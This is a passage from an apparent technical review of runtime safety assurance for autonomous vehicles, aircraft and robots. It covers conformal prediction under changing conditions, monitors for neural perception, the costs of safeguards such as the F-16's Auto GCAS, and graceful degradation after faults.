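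In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use a less wasteful method. They score each past trip by its largest prediction error at any time and for any other road user. They first divide each error by the typical error for predictions that far ahead, so that errors several seconds ahead do not dominate. The 90th smallest of 99 such scores then gives a limit that holds for an entire new trip with 90% probability. The limit still has to be wider than one for a single moment, because one bad prediction gives the whole trip a high score.

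### Why new conditions break the promise

If the engineers collected their 99 errors in light traffic, the limit may be far too small in a crowd. Pedestrians who have to walk around one another are harder to predict, so a new error is more likely to rank near the top than near the bottom. The 0.6-metre limit might then cover only 60% of cases, and the engineers could not tell this from the calculation.

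*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), a paper about when optimisation software can stop searching, proves that a change in conditions of size ρ reduces coverage by at most ρ. Here ρ is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If ρ is 0.05, a 90% guarantee falls to no less than 85%, but it is difficult to find out how large ρ is.

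The system may cause the change itself. If a robot starts keeping farther from people, they may walk differently around it, and the errors recorded under its old behaviour no longer apply. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this problem in groups of interacting machines, where updating the safety margins can invalidate the guarantee on which those margins depend. Its method compares the errors before and after an update and adds an allowance for the difference.

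### Methods for shifting conditions

One approach gives more weight to past cases that resemble the present. In heavy traffic, for example, an error recorded in heavy traffic would count for more than one recorded on an empty road. The guarantee then depends on the weights, which usually have to be estimated, according to *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026). The paper therefore uses a range for each weight and makes the prediction wide enough for every combination of weights within those ranges.

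Robust conformal prediction instead widens the limit enough to cover any change up to a chosen size. The guarantee fails if engineers choose too small a size, but if they choose too large a one, the car may find no path that counts as safe. Rahaman and colleagues reduce this problem by producing calibration data that resembles current conditions. They train a generative model on prediction errors from several environments and a measurable feature of each, such as traffic density. In operation, the car measures this feature, the model generates several hundred plausible errors for it, and the planner calculates its limit from those. A further allowance covers the difference between generated and real errors.

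The test used a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving vehicles. Across ten environments, those vehicles' movements differed more and more from the original conditions, and five of the environments were new to the generative model. A planner that kept its original limit collided often if it planned the whole trip at the start. Replanning at every step prevented many of the collisions, even when the predictions fell outside their limits. With both the generated errors and the extra allowance, the planner stayed almost perfectly safe and met its 90% coverage target in all ten environments.

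The result depends on measuring the right feature. Traffic density, for example, would not help if ice made drivers less predictable. The guarantee also assumes that the planner can find a safe path at every step. Generating the errors and planning took less than half a second per step on a desktop computer, but the simulated vehicle moved in steps of 0.125 seconds, so a real vehicle might need faster hardware.

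Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about how conditions change. It adjusts the miss rate used to calculate the limit after each prediction:

δ(next) = δ(now) + γ(δ − e)

Here δ is the target miss rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and e is 1 if the last error exceeded its limit and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the adjusted rate by 0.0045, which widens the next limit. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

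In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) used this rule to predict collisions of a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car. The car used 21 laser beams to steer through corridors, and its monitor predicted five steps ahead. When five beams failed, a monitor that made no allowance for errors in its trajectory predictions detected 48% of the coming collisions, and one with ordinary conformal prediction detected 56%. Adaptive conformal prediction, combined with retraining on the predictor's worst errors, did better than the alternatives in nearly all tests. Without the retraining, wide limits would have caused too many false alarms.

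The method's guarantee is weak, especially over short runs. With these settings, the average miss rate over T steps is certain to be within 181/T of the target. The racing car's runs lasted at most 200 steps, for which this allows a difference of 0.9, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target takes about 18,000 steps. Even then, the misses could all occur at the most dangerous moments, because the guarantee covers only their average. Rahaman and colleagues prefer robust conformal prediction for this reason, but Lin and colleagues think its assumption of a bounded change may be unrealistic.

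*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) weights each miss by the harm it could cause. A miss near a pedestrian widens the next limits much more than a miss on an empty road. This makes a second bad prediction in the same situation less likely to cause harm, but the limits widen only after the first one.

### Recognising when a neural network may be wrong

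All these calibration methods require measuring how large past errors were. This is usually impossible for a camera-based detector in operation, because the true position of the runway or the pedestrian is unknown. A monitor therefore has to use indirect signs that the detector may be wrong.

The simplest sign that a neural network may be wrong is a low confidence score from the network itself. A runway detector might report a runway with a score of 0.95, and the monitor could reject any detection below 0.7. But neural networks are often very confident when they are wrong. Many monitors therefore try to recognise unfamiliar inputs, such as images that are much darker than those in the training data.

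A system can stay safe in unfamiliar conditions. Lin and colleagues trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the strength of gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of the movements were extremely unlikely under the training conditions, yet the pole stayed upright. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs would have raised needless alarms in these cases. Conversely, a network can make mistakes on images that closely resemble its training data.

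*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks whether the aircraft is within its operational design domain, for example no more than 3 nautical miles from the runway and with its wings tilted at most 10 degrees. Another measures the image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. A model monitor checks the network's internal values and rejects the result if they fall outside the ranges recorded when the network was right.

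The monitors were tested on 2,212 images of 79 runways that were absent from the network's training data. By a strict standard of accuracy, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The final column of the table, derived from the published results, gives the error rate among the images each monitor accepted.

| Monitor | Errors caught (% of all images) | Errors missed (% of all images) | Correct results rejected (% of all images) | Error rate among accepted images |
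|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operational design domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar image | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Model's internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so results on the accepted images were only slightly more reliable than results on all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

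The monitor for unfamiliar images was much more useful when the researchers added fog, blur or noise. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and this monitor rejected all of them. The model monitor caught errors on only 5% of images, because the noise disrupted the internal values it used. Simple image checks are therefore a sensible first step, although they add little when the images are normal.

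*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) tries to avoid this dependence on the network's internal values. It predicts when a detector has missed a person by comparing the detector with a separate, more general vision model. This can expose failures even when the detector's internal values look normal, if the two models do not make the same mistake.

### Turning sensor errors into safe commands

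Rejecting an image leaves the controller without an estimate. A perception contract lets the controller keep using uncertain estimates by specifying, for each true state, which outputs the perception system may produce. The contract must satisfy conformance, meaning that the real outputs always stay within the specified range, and correctness, meaning that the whole system stays safe for every output in that range. Păsăreanu and colleagues' assumption for the taxiing aircraft has a similar purpose but concerns sequences of estimates.

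For the car and the wall, a contract might allow any distance estimate within 0.5 metres of the true distance. During operation the car has only the estimate, so it uses the contract to work out which true distances are possible. An estimate of 8 metres could come from any true distance between 7.5 and 8.5 metres, so the car chooses a command that would be safe at 7.5 metres.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tested this approach on a simulated car that used two neural networks to follow its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. They built the contract from about 5,000 pairs of true states and network outputs, collected during three hours of driving. At each step, another neural network estimated the range of states that could have produced the current output, and the controller acted as if the car were in the riskiest of them.

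The test covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six weather conditions and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure with the neural networks. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and increased the time to complete them by 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state was outside the estimated range at some point, so conformance did not hold.

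Nine of the 12 failures involved the same controller, while another controller completed all 18 of its scenarios safely. A perception error of a given size may therefore be harmless with one controller and dangerous with another. In separate tests, the estimated range contained the true state only 91.2% of the time, which is far too low to guarantee safety by itself.

The method also requires a ranking of states by risk, in which any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. This is reasonable when states are ranked by distance to a wall, but harder to satisfy for a car with hazards on both sides, because steering away from one brings it closer to the other.

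A contract built from data depends on the conditions in which engineers collected that data. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which applied the idea to automatic landing, acknowledges that its contracts make sense only if those conditions stay the same in service. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how much of the guarantee remains in a new environment.

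Engineers replace each error probability in the model with a range. For example, the model might allow the network to misjudge a position between 5% and 8% of the time. A model checker then finds the highest probability of failure, β, for any values within these ranges. Engineers also use data from the new environment to estimate the probability, 1 − γ, that the network's error rates there fall within the ranges. This gives a nested guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

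If β is 2% and γ is 5%, the overall probability of safety is at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%. If fog makes the network much less accurate, γ rises and the guarantee weakens gradually instead of becoming false without warning. But this check needs data from the new environment in which the true positions are known, so engineers have to do it before they rely on the system there.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that perception systems report their uncertainty with every output, and report "unknown" when their assumptions fail. The rest of the system can then respond to the uncertainty, for example by slowing the vehicle. If the perception system reports only its best guess, the controller cannot treat an uncertain pedestrian detection differently from a certain one.

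### Counting accidents as well as detections

Researchers often evaluate monitors by how accurately they detect errors. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained a monitor to predict collisions up to three seconds ahead from the internal signals of a complete driving system. They searched in simulation for situations the monitor misjudged, then retrained it on them. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the share of dangerous moments it detected was 15.2 percentage points higher than the best alternative's in one type of scenario and 23.8 points higher in another.

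This is a clear improvement in detection, but it does not show how many collisions the monitor would prevent. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that three seconds may not be enough time to intervene. The false alarm rate is also per frame, so a system that checks ten frames per second would average one false alarm every two seconds.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) tested monitors that could change a simulated car's behaviour on difficult routes. A rule-based check of each planned trajectory reduced collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route. However, the share of routes completed successfully fell from 63.4% to 60.0%, because the check rejected unsafe plans without providing better ones. When the check also used better information about the surroundings, collisions fell to 0.050 per route and successful completions rose to 74.0%, because the car's perception system detected more real hazards and reported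 fewer false ones.

In a separate comparison, a monitor slowed the car whenever the planner's confidence scores did not clearly favor one trajectory. This reduced the share of successful routes from 63.8% to 46.3%. Low confidence may be a sign of trouble, but slowing down does not get a car past an obstacle that blocks its lane. These results come from a simulator and one driving network, but they show why detection accuracy alone is not enough to choose a monitor.

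### Why most alarms may be false

Even a very accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if danger is rare. Suppose a monitor detects 99% of dangers and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of safe checks. If one check in 100,000 involves real danger, the monitor will raise about 100 false alarms for every correct one.

| In ten million checks | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 99 |
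| Safe | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |

Only 99 of the roughly 10,100 alarms, about 1%, are real. At ten checks per second, the monitor would raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds. If each alarm triggered an emergency stop, the car would be unusable and might cause accidents behind it. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

Test results can hide this problem. If half of the test cases are dangerous, 99.9% of the same monitor's alarms appear correct. Engineers therefore need to know how common danger is in service before judging whether a monitor's false alarm rate is acceptable.

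One remedy is to act only after two alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, this would cut the false alarms in ten million checks from about 10,000 to 10 and still catch 98 of the 100 dangers, so about 91% of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice, the glare that confuses a camera in one frame is usually still there in the next, so the improvement is smaller. Waiting for a second alarm also adds a delay, which the robust safe set has to account for. In the wall example, an extra 0.1 seconds lowers the highest safe speed at 8 metres from 3.09 to 3.02 metres per second.

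## What do run-time safeguards cost in performance, and what have they prevented?

Safeguards act on their own false alarms, stopping a robot for no reason or making an aircraft abandon a manoeuvre that was going well. Safeguards can also rule out safe manoeuvres, make movement jerky and use up computing time. But one safeguard has saved at least a dozen pilots by stopping F-16 fighter jets from flying into the ground. Its designers ranked avoiding needless interventions above preventing crashes.

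### Measuring the costs

Hobbs and colleagues suggest several ways to compare how much safeguards interfere. The table applies these comparisons to systems from earlier sections and also includes computing time.

| Cost | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | Seconds or control steps in which the safeguard overrides the primary controller | Model predictive shielding controlled the hallway robot 44.7% of the time |
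| Abrupt changes | Difference between the requested and actual commands | Replacing the car's full acceleration with full braking changes the command by 2 metres per second squared |
| Acting too early | Time left before recovery becomes impossible | The F-16 system acts with less than 1.5 seconds left |
| Smaller operating range | Volume of the safe set | Allowing for uncertainty shrinks the car's safe set by 31% |
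| Computing time | Time per decision, compared with the control cycle | The delivery robot needed 0.028 of its 50 milliseconds on average |

These measures can rank safeguards differently. A control barrier filter may do worse than Simplex on the number of interventions but better on their size, because it intervenes earlier and changes the command less. A comparison is fair only if both safeguards are tested with the same primary controller, since a worse controller triggers more interventions.

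The volume of the safe set shows how much freedom the primary controller has. For the car that drives towards a wall, the set contains every safe combination of distance and speed. If the model is exact, the combinations within 8 metres of the wall cover an area of 21.3 on a graph of speed against distance. Allowing for weak brakes, position errors and a delay reduces this to 14.6. The reduction matters only if the car needs the combinations that were removed, so even a large one may have little effect on a slow trip.

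Computing time is a bigger problem on aircraft and spacecraft, whose computers have to be small and light and withstand vibration or radiation. Designers may then prefer a simple, fixed recovery manoeuvre to one optimised for each situation. Slow computation also adds to the delay that the safety margin has to cover. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), published by the standards organisation ASTM International, therefore requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

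### When to hand control back

An unlatched safeguard returns control as soon as the primary controller's command is safe again, which can cause the rapid switching described earlier. At ten decisions per second, the safeguard could intervene 300 times a minute.

A latched safeguard keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition holds. If the backup stays in control for at least two seconds each time, there will be fewer than 30 interventions a minute. The system also has time to move away from the safety boundary, so the primary controller's next mistake is less likely to require immediate intervention.

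The backup can return control after a fixed time, when the system reaches a particular state or when a person decides. In the Neural Simplex study, a simulated rover's main controller could regain control only when the rover was about twice as far from obstacles as when the controller lost it. Keeping the backup in control for longer reduces switching but delays the task, and the recovery manoeuvre may lead towards a different hazard.

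Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands near the boundary, which makes the switch between them smoother. But the blended command needs its own safety check. If the primary controller steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, the average of their commands may lead straight into it.

The ASTM standard recommends preventing frequent switching and requires that a switch cause no harmful transients, such as a sudden jolt. It also notes that returning control to the primary controller is sometimes impossible or undesirable. If the primary controller keeps requesting dangerous commands, the backup can remain in control.

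### Why Auto GCAS puts preventing collisions last

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. If that path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain on a stored map, the system carries out the manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

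Hobbs and colleagues list the system's main requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions.

To avoid doing harm, the system must not act when the aircraft is refuelling in flight, when it is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, or when a part the system relies on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot must also be able to interrupt a recovery.

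To avoid interfering, the system must not act during landings, and the pilot must be able to turn it off. Pilots can also choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying, which causes fewer needless interventions but offers less protection.

This order makes sense because a collision avoidance system protects nobody while it is off. Suppose one version could prevent 98% of crashes into the ground and every pilot left it on. A more sensitive version could prevent 99.9%, but its false alarms led one pilot in ten to turn it off. If those pilots were as likely to crash as the others, the more sensitive version would prevent only about 90% of crashes.

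During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. People tend to expect machines to be perfect at first, and quickly lose trust in them after mistakes. A needless pull-up is also hard to ignore because it interrupts whatever the pilot was doing with the aircraft. False alarms in an automatic lift door are only a minor nuisance, so designers can accept more of them to avoid closing the door on someone.

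### The pilot study behind the 1.5-second limit

To avoid needless pull-ups, the designers had to know when an attentive pilot would already have reacted. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. After each run, they rated the timing and aggressiveness of the recovery and their own anxiety.

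The researchers measured the timing as "time available", which is zero when the recovery would just scrape the ground. They used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds, and did not count an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began with less time available than that. By then, an attentive pilot who wanted to avoid the ground would normally have pulled up.

The limit leaves little room for error. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 400 knots loses about 150 metres of height in 1.5 seconds. The system therefore needs an accurate map and a good prediction of the recovery, because an error in either could make it act too late or interrupt a pilot who is in no danger.

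### What Auto GCAS has prevented

The rescue over Arizona described in the first section took place on 5 May 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The student's instructor, flying nearby, radioed him to recover as he fell through 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, and the aircraft also gave spoken warnings. The student was unconscious, so a monitor that could only warn him would almost certainly have failed. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

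By that August, the system had been in service for less than two years and had been credited with saving four pilots. The US Air Force's count has since risen to 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved.

These counts depend on judging what would have happened without the system. That is easy when the pilot was unconscious, but harder when the pilot was disoriented and might have recovered at the last moment. The 1.5-second limit makes the judgement more reliable, because the system acts only when very little time is left.

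Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent almost three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

The F-35 received the technology in 2019, and the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week (2026). Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin will supply Israel with a system that can take control of an F-16 to prevent a crash, in a deal worth tens of millions of dollars.

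Adding more safeguards creates a new problem, because avoiding one hazard may lead to another. A system that prevents collisions between aircraft might make one dive when the ground is close. The US Air Force's developers are therefore combining air and ground collision avoidance in one system, which can reject any manoeuvre that would hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues note that a combined system produces better manoeuvres than separate safeguards but costs much more. Separate safeguards are easier to verify and upgrade, but someone has to decide which has priority when they conflict, for example when an aircraft can avoid the ground only by entering forbidden airspace.

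### Does a controller learn to depend on its safeguard?

Many learned controllers use reinforcement learning, trying actions and learning from a numerical reward. A safeguard can prevent accidents during training, but the controller may then never learn to avoid danger by itself.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in a two- or three-dimensional simulation. They compared two learning algorithms, four types of safeguard and several ways of using the safeguards in training. They repeated each combination with ten random starting points and tested every finished controller 100 times, with and without its safeguard.

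In the docking tasks, the spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target. Its speed limit was about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres and decreased as it got closer. The table shows the two-dimensional results for one learning algorithm, with a Simplex safeguard that used a stored safe set. A penalty means that the controller lost reward when it broke a speed limit or, if it trained with the safeguard, when the safeguard intervened.

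| Training | Docked with safeguard on | Steps with an intervention, per run | Docked with safeguard off | Steps over a speed limit, per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, no penalty | 60% | 269 | 47% | 132 |
| No safeguard, penalty | 67% | 1.0 | 68% | 1.1 |
| Safeguard, no penalty | 85% | 242 | 83% | 155 |
| Safeguard, penalty | 88% | 1.1 | 89% | 1.2 |

Controllers that trained with the safeguard but no penalty still docked 83% of the time when run without it, but they exceeded a speed limit on about two-thirds of their steps. The success rate alone would not have revealed this problem. Controllers that trained with neither a safeguard nor a penalty also exceeded a limit on about half of their steps. The main cause was therefore the reward, which did not favor obeying the limits in either group. Adding the penalty almost eliminated speeding, whether or not controllers trained with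 the safeguard.

Controllers depended more clearly on a safeguard that simulated its backup than on one that used a stored set. In the two-dimensional task, turning the safeguard off cut the success rate from 92% to 34% for controllers trained without a penalty, and from 73% to 46% for those trained with one. In the three-dimensional task, controllers trained with a penalty did slightly better without the safeguard, at 92% compared with 89%. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers sometimes become dependent on the safeguard, and that this is partly due to chance, since it varied with the random starting point.

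Controllers trained on the safeguard's corrected commands, as if those commands had been their own, performed badly. In the task shown in the table, they never docked, even with the safeguard on. This agrees with the pendulum experiment by Phan and colleagues, in which controllers trained in a similar way never learned the consequences of their mistakes.

### Can a safeguard cost nothing?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal safety filter does not reduce the performance a controller can eventually reach. An ideal filter changes a command only if that command could take the system out of the largest possible safe set. It therefore never changes the commands of a safe strategy, and it makes any other strategy safe, so the best strategy with the filter performs exactly as well as the best safe strategy.

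In one study, a simulated car had to reach a goal among pillars or drive quickly around a circle inside a wall. One safety filter accepted a command only if a simulation showed that the car could still stop safely afterwards, and it prevented every violation during training. A second filter, which used a neural network to approximate the safe set, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two standard training methods that had no filter. With either filter, the controllers performed at least as well by the end of training as those trained with the standard methods.

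The proof requires the filter to stay in place after training, whereas Hamilton and colleagues tested what happens when it is removed. The results are compatible because a controller can perform perfectly with its filter and still be dangerous without it.

A real filter that allows for uncertainty in the machine's brakes and sensors has a smaller safe set than the largest one possible for that machine. It may therefore block the best safe strategy, which an ideal filter would allow. The proof covers performance after enough training but not how long the training takes.

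Several other experiments support training with the filter that the controller will later use. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In simulation, robots that used the same filter in training and play won more often than robots trained with any of eight other safety methods. Because the filter handled safety, the game strategy could be trained mainly to win. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), controllers trained without the safeguard and its penalty had to update their commands 1.3 to 1.8 times as often as those trained with both, in three simulated tasks. The experiment removed both at once, so it does not show how much each contributed.

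Researchers disagree about whether to penalise a controller in training when the safety filter intervenes. Hamilton and colleagues recommend a penalty because it makes the controller less likely to depend on the filter. *FAITH* (2026) proposes leaving safety out of the reward, so that the controller can adapt to the filter without balancing two goals. Leaving safety out is reasonable if the filter will always be available, but the penalty is a sensible precaution if the filter may fail or someone may turn it off.

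### What flight tests add

A safeguard lets engineers test an unverified controller on a real aircraft, where the air, sensors and delays differ from those in a simulator. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) describes a test in which the X-62A, a modified F-16, flew under AI control and used infrared sensor data to guide itself into position to intercept a real T-38 jet. This is a demanding test of the controller, but a successful intercept reveals little about a safeguard unless the controller issues a dangerous command.

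In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, Costello, Jewell and Xu studied a UH-1 helicopter that chose its own landing sites. Its software was programmed rather than trained, but the tests show how engineers can limit an autonomous system in flight. The helicopter used a laser scanner to find a clear area 10 metres across, surrounded by another 10 metres free of obstacles. It kept checking the site during the approach and flew back to a holding point if the site became unsuitable.

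The helicopter could complete the mission in controlled conditions, but it lacked a pilot's judgement in situations its designers had not anticipated, such as unfamiliar obstacles or several faults at once.

### Does a safeguard invite a worse controller?

Developers might put less effort into a primary controller if they expect a safeguard to correct its mistakes. The safeguard would then need to be much more reliable. In the earlier example, the safeguard could fail on one dangerous error in 100,000 and still meet the target, because the primary controller made only one such error in 10,000 hours. If the controller made one every hour, the safeguard could fail on only one in a billion. Showing this by testing would take three billion failure-free trials instead of 300,000.

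People can also become worse at a task that a machine does for them. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports that a US aviation safety committee warned that relying too much on autopilots and losing the skill of flying by hand can contribute to fatal crashes into the ground. This concern applies less directly to Auto GCAS, which does none of the routine flying, but a pilot who trusts it might take more risks near the ground.

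The ASTM standard recommends, but does not require, that designers avoid using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed primary controller. This still allows a neural network that nobody can fully verify, because a controller can be well designed and tested even if the evidence falls short of what aviation normally requires. Hobbs and colleagues similarly expect designers to have some confidence in the primary controller before they add a safeguard. Designers can check this by testing the controller in simulation with the safeguard off and counting its violations as well as its successes.

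## How should a system degrade when it can no longer do its whole task?

A system that loses a sensor or a motor can often continue with part of its task, for example by moving more slowly. Engineers have to decide in advance what it may give up, what it must still guarantee, and where it can safely come to rest. A delivery robot can stop where it is, but an aeroplane has to keep flying until it lands. Two incidents with driverless taxis in San Francisco show that a fallback sensible in one situation can cause harm in another.

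### What a degraded mode has to specify

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote assurance-case templates for the UK defence laboratory Dstl, describe four levels of response to a problem. A vehicle can correct its course, continue with less speed or capability, halt in a state from which it can resume, or abort.

Continuing with less capability is the hardest of these to define. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robots, warns against treating a degraded mode as normal operation with worse performance. Each mode needs explicit limits on what the system may do. For a delivery robot with two cameras, engineers might define three modes.

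| Mode | What the robot still promises | What triggers the mode | What permits a return to full operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operation | To stay 2 metres from people and deliver within 30 minutes | None | None |
| Slow | To stay 2 metres from people and deliver eventually | One camera fails | Both cameras have worked for a full minute |
| Stationary | Not to move | Both cameras fail | A person has inspected the robot and restarted it |

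The slow mode needs its own safety calculation. Suppose the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared and normally detects people 10 metres away. If this leaves it 8 metres to stop, its highest safe speed is 4 metres per second, assuming the people stand still. If it detects them at only 3 metres with one camera, it has 1 metre to stop, and its highest safe speed falls to 1.4 metres per second.

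The one-minute wait keeps the robot from switching back and forth between modes when a camera has a loose connection. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a robot resume only after the original problem is resolved and its permission to act has been renewed. It also recommends limiting automatic retries, because each one can add wear, delay or unwanted contact.

The survey sorts test results into four outcomes, according to whether the robot finished its task and whether it stayed safe. For example, a delivery robot that stops safely before delivering is a safe failure. Delivering after brushing against a pedestrian is an unsafe success, which would score higher if the test counted only deliveries. The survey also separates justified stops from unnecessary ones, because a robot that stops at every shadow is safe but can't do its job.

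### When is it safe to stop?

A fail-safe system responds to a failure by entering a state that is safe without further control. A fail-operational system keeps performing its essential functions after a failure. Which design is suitable depends on whether the machine has a safe resting state and how long it takes to reach it.

A delivery robot on a pavement can be fail-safe. If its brakes engage whenever the power is off, even a total power failure brings it to a halt. An aeroplane may be an hour from the nearest runway, so enough of its engines, controls and computers have to keep working until it lands.

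A robot lifting a patient out of bed can't just switch off, because it might drop the patient, and freezing in place would leave the patient hanging. The robot may have to lower the patient back onto the bed before it stops, which takes working motors and enough battery charge. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore recommends checking, before a task begins, that the robot has enough energy for both the task and a safe recovery. Balance, load support and braking should also work without a network connection.

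Spare parts help only if they don't fail together, and two sensors may share a power supply, a clock or the same training data.

A car on a motorway falls between the two designs. It can rest safely once it has stopped in a suitable place, but braking from 30 metres per second at 4 metres per second squared takes 7.5 seconds and about 112 metres. Its brakes, steering and some of its sensors have to keep working for that long, whatever fault made it stop.

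### Lowering a requirement and raising it again

Engineers often design the response to a fault and the return to normal separately, and then have to write extra rules to coordinate them. Chu and Garlan (2024), in *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation*, use one method for both. Their method weakens a requirement the system can no longer meet and strengthens it again when conditions improve.

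Their example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the seabed. Its thrusters should provide 100 newtons so that it finishes on time, but its designers would accept as little as 50. In signal temporal logic, the requirement becomes

always (thrust > p), with p between 50 and 100 newtons

The vehicle starts with p at 100. When a thruster fails, an event detector starts a search for a new value of p. A model of the vehicle predicts the thrust and movement that each possible sequence of actions would produce. An optimiser then chooses the actions and p together, so that the vehicle can meet the new requirement and the requirement changes as little as possible. If the remaining thrusters can provide only slightly more than 50 newtons, p falls to 50. When the failed thruster works again, the detector starts a search for the strongest requirement the vehicle can meet, and p returns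 to 100.

The optimiser measures the change by comparing margins, which show how far a signal is from breaking a requirement. If the predicted thrust is 110 newtons now and 80 newtons a second later, the margin is −20 against a requirement of 100 newtons and 10 against a requirement of 70, so lowering the requirement to 70 weakens it by 30. This is more than necessary, because the vehicle would also meet a requirement just below 80, which weakens it by only about 20. Different actions might reduce the change further. If a spare thruster could keep the thrust just above 95 newtons, the requirement would have to fall by only 5.

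This search is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with both whole-number choices, such as which thrusters to turn on, and continuous quantities, such as speed. The same method can relax a time limit. When visibility falls below 20 metres, the vehicle normally has 5 seconds to get within 10 metres of the pipeline. The optimiser may extend this limit to up to 15 seconds so that the vehicle can dive more slowly in murky water.

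In principle, the system should weaken a requirement as soon as its surroundings could behave in a way that makes the requirement impossible to meet. Checking for this continually would take too much computing time, so the detector looks for specified events, such as a thruster failure or a drop in visibility. The method therefore may not respond to a problem that its designers did not specify.

Chu and Garlan tested the method in 100 simulated missions with randomly chosen faults, visibility and starting positions. They compared it with TOMASys, an existing method that responds to each problem with actions fixed at design time. For example, TOMASys always made the vehicle dive by a set amount when it lost sight of the pipeline.

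| Result | Adjustable requirements | Fixed responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of pipeline inspected | 86.10 metres | 49.63 metres |
| Standard deviation between missions | 36.68 metres | 23.30 metres |

The 73% improvement is much larger than chance would explain over 100 missions, although the results also varied more between missions. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from adjusting the requirements, because the new method also replanned its actions while TOMASys did not.

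On a desktop computer, the extra computation took an average of 0.35 seconds per 0.5-second control cycle. A slower onboard computer could miss that deadline. The optimiser found no solution in just under 2% of its attempts, so the vehicle needs a simple fallback for those cases. The model ignored water currents, which might push a real vehicle off its predicted course.

Chu and Garlan say their method is unsuitable for hard safety limits, such as those of a collision avoidance system. Engineers can let the optimiser adjust thrust and timing while a separate safety filter enforces a fixed minimum distance from obstacles, so that the vehicle slows down or arrives late before it compromises safety.

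### How slowing down buys time

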